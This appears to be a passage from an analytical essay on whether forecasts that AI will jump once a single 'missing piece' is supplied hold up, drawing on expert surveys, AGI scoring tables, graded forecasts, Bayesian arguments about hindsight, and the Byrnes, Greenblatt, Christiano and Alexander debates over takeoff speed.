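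(A cognitive architecture is a design that joins separate modules for memory, perception, planning and so on. The survey offered seven further options, and each got 29% or less.)

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the combination behind AlexNet and the systems that followed it, came fourth, fifth and sixth. AlexNet had won its contest shortly before the survey began, so some respondents had presumably heard about it. However, more than a third of respondents chose each of the three, and the gap between first and fourth place, about 81 people to 67, could easily be chance. The experts had listed the right parts among half a dozen others that seemed about as promising, so anyone deciding where to put research money would have learned very little from the ranking.

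Müller and Bostrom warn against reading much into the list, which they describe as an eclectic mix of options. Many of the people they asked had attended conferences they organised, and about two thirds of those they contacted did not reply. Choices also varied between groups of respondents. Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) was chosen by 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence and by none of those among the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

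### The gaps people name now

Since 2022 the list of proposed missing pieces has changed. That year Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was hitting a wall because it lacked symbolic reasoning, the explicit manipulation of rules and variables. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published a plan for machines with world models, which would let them predict events around them and the effects of their own actions. Others name data efficiency, continual learning or long-term memory. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six unsolved problems, including continual learning, data efficiency and reliability, and argues that language models have made no progress on any of them.

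In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such lists into measurements. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and make each worth ten points. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
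| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so it does not carry what it learns in one session into the next.

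How much this zero matters depends on how the parts combine. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one, but they also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. They warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would still be severely limited. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same data with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a very low score sharply lowers the total. On this measure, GPT-5's working memory falls from about 44% to 2% because its score for sounds is zero. Applied strictly to all ten abilities, the method would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, although GPT-5 is plainly far more useful.

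This is because people find workarounds, such as pasting a whole codebase into the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) or connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the table to make a forecast. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models but smaller than the transformer. Adam Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja expressed more confidence in these figures after seeing newer models. This is a good example of a missing-piece forecast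 that can be graded, because it specifies the part, the measure and the date. The implied jump on that measure is small, however, since filling the memory gap could add at most ten points.

Symbolic reasoning is the gap named since 2022 that has narrowed the most. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Most of this ability came from training language models to reason at length in writing, which is not what Marcus proposed. The prediction that deep learning would stall without a new kind of component has done badly, even allowing for a supporter's fair points that these systems also write programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools, and that the written reasoning itself consists of symbols.

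World models are harder to judge. Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models of 2025 were only slightly better than chance at telling whether the events in a video were physically possible. But scores on a test of spatial reasoning had risen from 43.8% to 70.8% in about fifteen months without any new type of component. The human average was 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary progress to continue, while LeCun thinks progress needs a different design, and it is not yet clear who is right.

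On data efficiency, the evidence from 2026 supports the people who named it as a bottleneck. Developers train large models on trillions of words, while a person hears perhaps a hundred million by adolescence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on a test that puts models into unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules they have to discover. Both models have since had successors, so these scores only describe the spring of 2026. Data efficiency may also not be a single missing piece. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency" is a crude label for a tangle of abilities, and that learning to drive, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a mathematical problem may not be the same skill.

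Continual learning is the most popular candidate for the missing piece. The post *Continual Learning* describes it that way for AGI in its title, and gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. Companies were spending heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

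Developers have made substantial progress in 2026 without resolving the dilemma. The research group METR estimates the longest tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length reached three hours in April, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have made no progress on reliability. Developers achieved this mainly with larger context windows, notes that agents keep for themselves, and more training. The result does not show that these substitutes will work for a job that lasts a year.

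Whether a missing part proved decisive also depends on what it was supposed to make possible. If people can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, they won't agree on which part was holding it back. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that it had arrived, apparently referring to GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and then argued from ten requirements in a bet of his own, although he had helped write the 2025 definition.

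### Forecasts with numbers attached

People who name a bottleneck usually imply that progress will be slow until somebody removes it. Dated numerical forecasts make that implication testable. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with the results. The forecasts came from AI researchers, the public, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events).

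| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |
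| Length of task AI completes four times out of five, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most people. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

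One of Todd's mistakes was to expect a bottleneck between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, but the gap turned out to be small, or at least quick to cross. His broader prediction was that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all keep working until 2028, which in effect meant that AI would not need a new part for several years. So far, all four have kept working.

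Todd attributes his low numbers partly to arithmetic. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so early progress looks negligible and later progress looks like a leap. A forecaster who sees a score near zero may conclude that something is missing even though the score is still doubling regularly. The ARC-AGI-3 scores could reflect this effect or a real gap, and two scores below half a percent aren't enough to tell which.

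These results are evidence against using named bottlenecks to predict slow progress, but weaker evidence than five misses in the same direction would suggest. All five cover the same short period, and the faster trend since 2024 explains most of them. If progress had been slower, the same forecasters might have looked too optimistic.

### How to draw a fair sample

Other graders of AI forecasts reached the opposite conclusion from Todd. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The Ledger collects "the loudest" predictions, which mostly come from famous people promising dramatic changes soon. One success in five is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere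 from about 1% to 72%. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so its success rate would be zero even if forecasters were nearly always right.

Of the older cases in this section (Bar-Hillel, Cyc, the Winograd schemas, layer-by-layer training and Moravec), only Moravec named a part that arrived and clearly made the difference. But these cases have the same defect. People still talk about them because each makes a good story, and a prediction that quietly came true seldom does.

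A fair sample would have to start from documents chosen without hindsight. A researcher could draw a few hundred papers at random from the main AI conferences of, say, 1985, 1995, 2005 and 2015. Readers would copy out every statement, however dull, that AI needs some part to do some task. Before looking up what happened, they would write down how to judge whether the part was supplied, whether the task was done, and whether the part mattered. Two people would then grade each prediction separately. Unresolved predictions would stay in the total, since dropping them would favour whichever kind of forecast settles sooner.

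The graders would know roughly how AI developed, so they might read a vague sentence from 1995 as a prediction of deep learning. Fixing the criteria first limits this but can't prevent it. Counting the predictions is also a problem, because fifty papers that repeat Feigenbaum's complaint contain only one prediction.

Such a sample would measure false alarms, like the diplomatic cables that looked important in 1979 but historians later passed over. It would miss the parts that nobody named. To find those, a second researcher would start from components that ablation tests have shown to matter, such as attention or ReLU, and search earlier papers for anyone who had asked for something similar. With 100 settled and independent predictions, a success rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

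## How much does this weaken missing-piece forecasts about AI?

Nobody has yet drawn a random sample of old predictions about AI, so people who forecast a jump still argue mostly from the inventions they happen to have heard of. The more readily people tell "one missing piece" stories when they aren't true, the less one of these stories should change anyone's mind.

### What one story is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 technologies really had one decisive late component, and that people tell a missing-piece story about 95% of those 20. That makes 19 true stories. The number of false ones depends on how often people tell the same kind of story about the other 80. The numbers here are only illustrative:

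| | People tell it about 10% of the others | People tell it about 60% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| True stories | 19 | 19 |
| False stories | 8 | 48 |
| Chance that a story is true | 19 ÷ 27 = 70% | 19 ÷ 67 = 28% |

This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If f is the share of the other technologies that get a story anyway, then:

chance that a story is true = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × f)

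A listener who has heard nothing about a technology should put the chance that it had a decisive late component at 20%. Hearing a "one missing piece" story about it raises this to 70% if storytellers are careful, but only to 28% if they are careless.

Nobody has measured f, but research on hindsight and last-step credit suggests it is well above 10%. Fischhoff's students rearranged the same twelve facts to suit whichever ending they had read, and courts and companies need a name to attach to an invention, whatever its history.

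Critics can use the formula to discount a story as evidence for a decisive component because of hindsight, but they can't use it to treat the story as evidence against one. Even if f rose to 95%, the story would leave the listener at 20%, where they started. The value of f also matters much less once somebody has measured performance before and after the event. The jump in explosive power in 1945, for example, is in the records, however people tell the story of the bomb.

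### Ten stories are not ten tests

A forecaster's ten weak stories would add up to a strong case if they were a random sample, but they don't, because people choose their examples.

If the history of technology contained 500 inventions, and either 25 or 250 of them had a decisive late component, someone looking for ten good examples could find them either way. A list of ten found like this is therefore almost no evidence of which number is right. Ten inventions drawn at random would be much better evidence, because the chance that all ten had a decisive late component would be over ten billion times higher if the number were 250 than if it were 25.

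Yudkowsky picked the examples of 2021 to fit the pattern, so they can show that jumps happen but not how often.

The stories also share their storytellers, who may all be too quick to tell them. The table gives two possible rates at which technologies get a missing-piece story, 27% and 67%. If we didn't know which was right, and ten technologies picked at random all had such a story, that result would be nearly 9,000 times more likely at the higher rate. We would mainly learn that people tell this story about almost anything.

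A worse omission is the components that arrived and changed little. A forecaster needs to know how often supplying a supposedly missing part brings a jump. If ten such parts did and ten didn't, the success rate is 50%. If ten did and 190 didn't, it is 5%. A list of the ten successes looks the same in both cases. Cyc's 30 million hand-written facts belong among the failures, as do many components that only specialists remember. Some cases also change from failure to success over time. Tesla's motor would have counted as a failure in 1890, when Westinghouse suspended work on it, and as a success five years later.

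Gradualists choose their examples too. Project Hindsight preferred weapons with comparable predecessors, which makes steady improvement easier to find. Averaging a skewed sample of jumps with a skewed sample of smooth trends doesn't produce a fair estimate.

### What is left of each claim

Large, sudden jumps have happened in the history of technology, but they appear to be uncommon. Even in AI Impacts' collection, which is biased towards jumps, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and some of those came from a big budget or a new purpose, with no late component involved. A forecaster relying only on history should therefore expect that any particular new component will probably not bring a jump in AI.

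A sudden jump in AI ability may be unlikely and still have a substantial chance of happening. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress in AI, put the chance of an abrupt takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, at about one in three. People who reject the historical argument altogether can still think the danger of a jump deserves a lot of preparation.

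The arguments about credit weaken these forecasts least. Whether Bell or Gray deserves credit for the telephone, and whether Hinton deserved his Nobel Prize, have no bearing on what will happen to AI. A forecaster can accept everything Lemley says about shared invention and still expect a jump, because equal credit is compatible with both case A and case B. The forecaster does need to know how good the other parts of today's AI systems are.

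Missing-piece forecasts about AI are weakest when they name the piece in advance. Experts correctly identified the problems of longitude and fixed nitrogen, but they named the wrong remedy for nitrogen, and AI researchers have a long record of naming gaps that later closed in some other way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some single component will make AI leap ahead. If a third of that belongs to components nobody has thought of, 20 percentage points remain for the ones people have named. With six equally plausible candidates, such as long-term memory or a world model, each gets about 3%, so betting on memory may be a mistake even if the 30% is worth taking seriously.

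### Arguments that need no historical examples

Defenders of missing-piece forecasts can give up the Wright brothers example and lose less than critics might hope, because some of their arguments don't rely on historical examples.

One argument for missing-piece forecasts is arithmetical. If a system's performance is the product of its parts, and one part is close to zero while the rest are good, then supplying that part will transform the system. This argument doesn't depend on historical examples. Critics can accept it and still question whether AI is such a system. If one part were really zero, today's AI would be useless, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. A defender can answer that the zero applies to a different purpose. A model that forgets everything between sessions may be excellent at writing a program and hopeless at managing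 a factory for a year. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the forecast to a jump in performance on long jobs, which people can test by looking at how AI does on jobs of increasing length.

Defenders also point out that the first working version of any invention is a jump from nothing. How much the jump matters depends on what the invention does. The first telescope and the first atomic bomb were both new, but only the bomb could destroy a city. Predicting that required looking at the physics, because an average over past inventions would not have shown it. On this view, predicting how much the first AGI will change requires asking what general intelligence can do, and a list of past inventions is irrelevant.

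Critics reply that first versions are usually poor. The first aeroplane flew a few hundred feet, and early cars were not much better than horses for most journeys. Physicists could explain that the bomb was different because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass. Suppose someone in 1800 thought that one new technology in twenty brings an enormous jump. On learning that a future bomb would use an unknown source of energy, they should have raised that estimate for the bomb. The equivalent news about AI would have to be a reason to think that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do. Defenders of the forecasts think there is such a reason, while critics see only larger versions of familiar systems, and historical examples can't settle the disagreement.

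The third argument is based on human evolution, the source of Yudkowsky's idea of a last gear, rather than on inventions. If a fairly small number of genetic changes made chemistry, law and rocketry possible, then for some designs of a mind, a small addition greatly widens the range of things it can do.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* sets out Christiano's answer. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and bred, which is quite different from favouring a species that "dominates the world". The traits a process selects for tend to change smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should improve more steadily in AI than it did among apes. This explains why apes may be a bad guide to timing, but it is a weaker argument against there being a small addition with a broad effect. Developers looking for usefulness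 might find such an addition sooner.

Critics can add that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to help the animal, so the human brain can't be a device that works only when complete. Defenders can reply that every ancestor of the modern steam engine worked too, yet someone who copies a modern engine part by part has nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Similarly, a partial copy of the human brain may not work, even though every ancestor of the brain did.

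### Do large gains in a crowded field need many changes?

Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because valuable fields attract people, and the more people have searched a field, the fewer easy and powerful ideas are left to find. The Wrights could make a large advance partly because few people thought flying machines were worth serious money, whereas many people in 2026 think AI is.

Day-to-day work on language models seems to support this. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, notes that an open-source model still closely resembles the 2017 transformer, a stack of three kinds of component, but that almost every detail has changed, through "big and little improvements in a hundred different directions". In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, 21 changes made training fifteen times faster, an average speedup of about 14% per change. *The nature of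 LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that one 9% speedup came from installing a newer version of a software library.

The longer record gives the critics less support. In the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the total gain in multiplicative terms. Forethought explains that the transformer's growing advantage at larger budgets can also look like a stream of small improvements. If developers only spent more on training each year and never improved the transformer, a chart that used the older LSTM as its baseline would still show better algorithms every year, while one that used the transformer would show no progress.

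A critic could answer that the transformer came from a smaller and poorer field. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all the improvements to the core learning method since 2018 together amount to perhaps a tenfold gain, and that none of them rivals the transformer. This fits the idea that big steps get rarer as a field becomes more crowded. But reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated gave around a tenfold gain on its own, arrived in 2024, when AI was already one of the most crowded fields. Crowding probably makes large single steps less common, but it clearly doesn't prevent them.

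### People in the gaps

The other main argument for gradual change is that people do whatever AI can't. If a project consists of 100 equally long tasks, AI might take over five of them, then fifteen, while people do the rest. The work speeds up as AI takes on more, and there is no single day when machines replace people.

A little arithmetic shows both the strength of this argument and where it gives out. If AI does its share almost instantly, and people can move to the tasks that remain, then:

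speed of the project = 1 ÷ (share of the tasks that people still do)

The project runs about 1.2 times as fast as before with 15 tasks automated, twice as fast with 50, ten times as fast with 90, and a hundred times as fast with 99. The first 90 tasks speed it up tenfold, and so do the next nine. People doing the tasks that haven't been automated therefore make the early part of the change very smooth, but they also make the later part steep, because by then their work limits the project's speed.

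Whether the end would look sudden depends on how quickly AI takes over those last nine tasks. If each takes a year, people have nine years to get used to it. Real AI also takes time to do its share of the work, which makes the curve less steep. Either way, this isn't a missing-piece story, because the last task to be automated would look decisive only because the others had been automated first, as in case B.

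### A jump forecast from the human brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn the way brains do, has made one of the most detailed recent forecasts of a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that language models will never manage certain large projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue. Byrnes thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that a different kind of AI will eventually have.

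Byrnes thinks the new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He estimates that going from a version that looks irrelevant to one far more capable than people would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast progress, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level ability.

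Almost none of Byrnes's case rests on the history of technology. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which appears to use roughly the same learning method throughout. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet the eight billion people who share it can learn to fly a drone or plan a factory without any change to it. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what it does. So there is at least one very powerful learning method that AI researchers have not found.

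Byrnes turns to history only to answer the objection that someone would have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are "rather rare" in technologies with great profit potential, and offers four exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (thickest nearer the hands) and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These are weak evidence about AI. Few people were working on better suitcases or digital money, so those examples fit the critics' rule about crowded fields quite well. Byrnes admits that chain reactions had to wait for nuclear physics, but asks why AI couldn't likewise be waiting for some missing understanding. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize and was proved with AI assistance in November 2026, after 167 years. That shows how long a hard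 problem can last, though $1 million is very little compared with what AI companies spend.

Byrnes uses the history of language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If developers found most of the available efficiency gains soon after adopting the transformer, developers of a new method might also get close to its limits quickly, which would make the takeoff sudden. But Byrnes adds that such analogies are not very strong evidence either way. Research on hindsight therefore barely weakens this forecast, whose weaknesses are elsewhere.

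In a comment beneath *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes the inference that a method with a simple core would take very little work to develop. Greenblatt says someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet getting from there to today's systems took years of research. Early versions of a brain-like method would probably be much less efficient than a brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. Developers would run them on huge clusters of chips, or combine them with language models, long before anyone could train one on a single graphics card. Byrnes had compared the new method to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games and took little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to superhuman would take 30 to 300 times more computation, and notes that programs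 took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go.

Byrnes's general reply to such arguments is that a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove and that lets the new AI do impressive things while keeping it from becoming superintelligent. He argues that critics can't just say, for each ingredient, that something else will be the limit. Greenblatt does name a limit, which is that early versions would be inefficient and improve slowly. Both sides are guessing how long that improvement would take, since nobody has built the kind of AI they disagree about.

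In 2025 Byrnes also expected language models to remain helpful tools, like programming software, and never to become independent researchers. That expectation looks much too low for mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, decades before most researchers in Todd's comparison had expected. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes regrets using the word "plateau" and compares language models to chess engines, which get better every year without any prospect of taking over the world. This makes the forecast harder to refute, because steady improvement no longer counts against it, but the company with $1 billion in revenue is still a usable test.

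### A historical forecast without a jump

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, relies on history much more than Byrnes does and comes to a different conclusion. Alexander lists six landmarks, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the written reasoning of 2024, and asks when the next one as important as the transformer might arrive. The estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the wait still to come is about as long as the wait so far. In a common mathematical form of the law, if a years have passed:

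chance of an arrival within the next t years = t ÷ (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of another advance on that scale is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within sixteen years and 25% within about five.

Alexander doesn't expect such an advance to bring a jump. Companies have no reason to risk a new method while larger language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, they would spend a few months trying alternatives they already knew about, and progress would continue from the same level at about the same rate. This assumes the alternatives would be ready to take over at that level, which is roughly what Byrnes denies.

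The dates depend heavily on which advances are listed. The list contains six successes and leaves out expert systems, Cyc and other methods that once looked like the future of AI. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as equal to the transformer, only two years have passed since the last advance, and the time needed for an even chance of another falls from nine years to two. Researchers also don't always recognise a landmark when it appears, so somebody may already have published an advance as large as the transformer. Much of the transformer's own advantage appeared only at budgets that nobody had in 2017.
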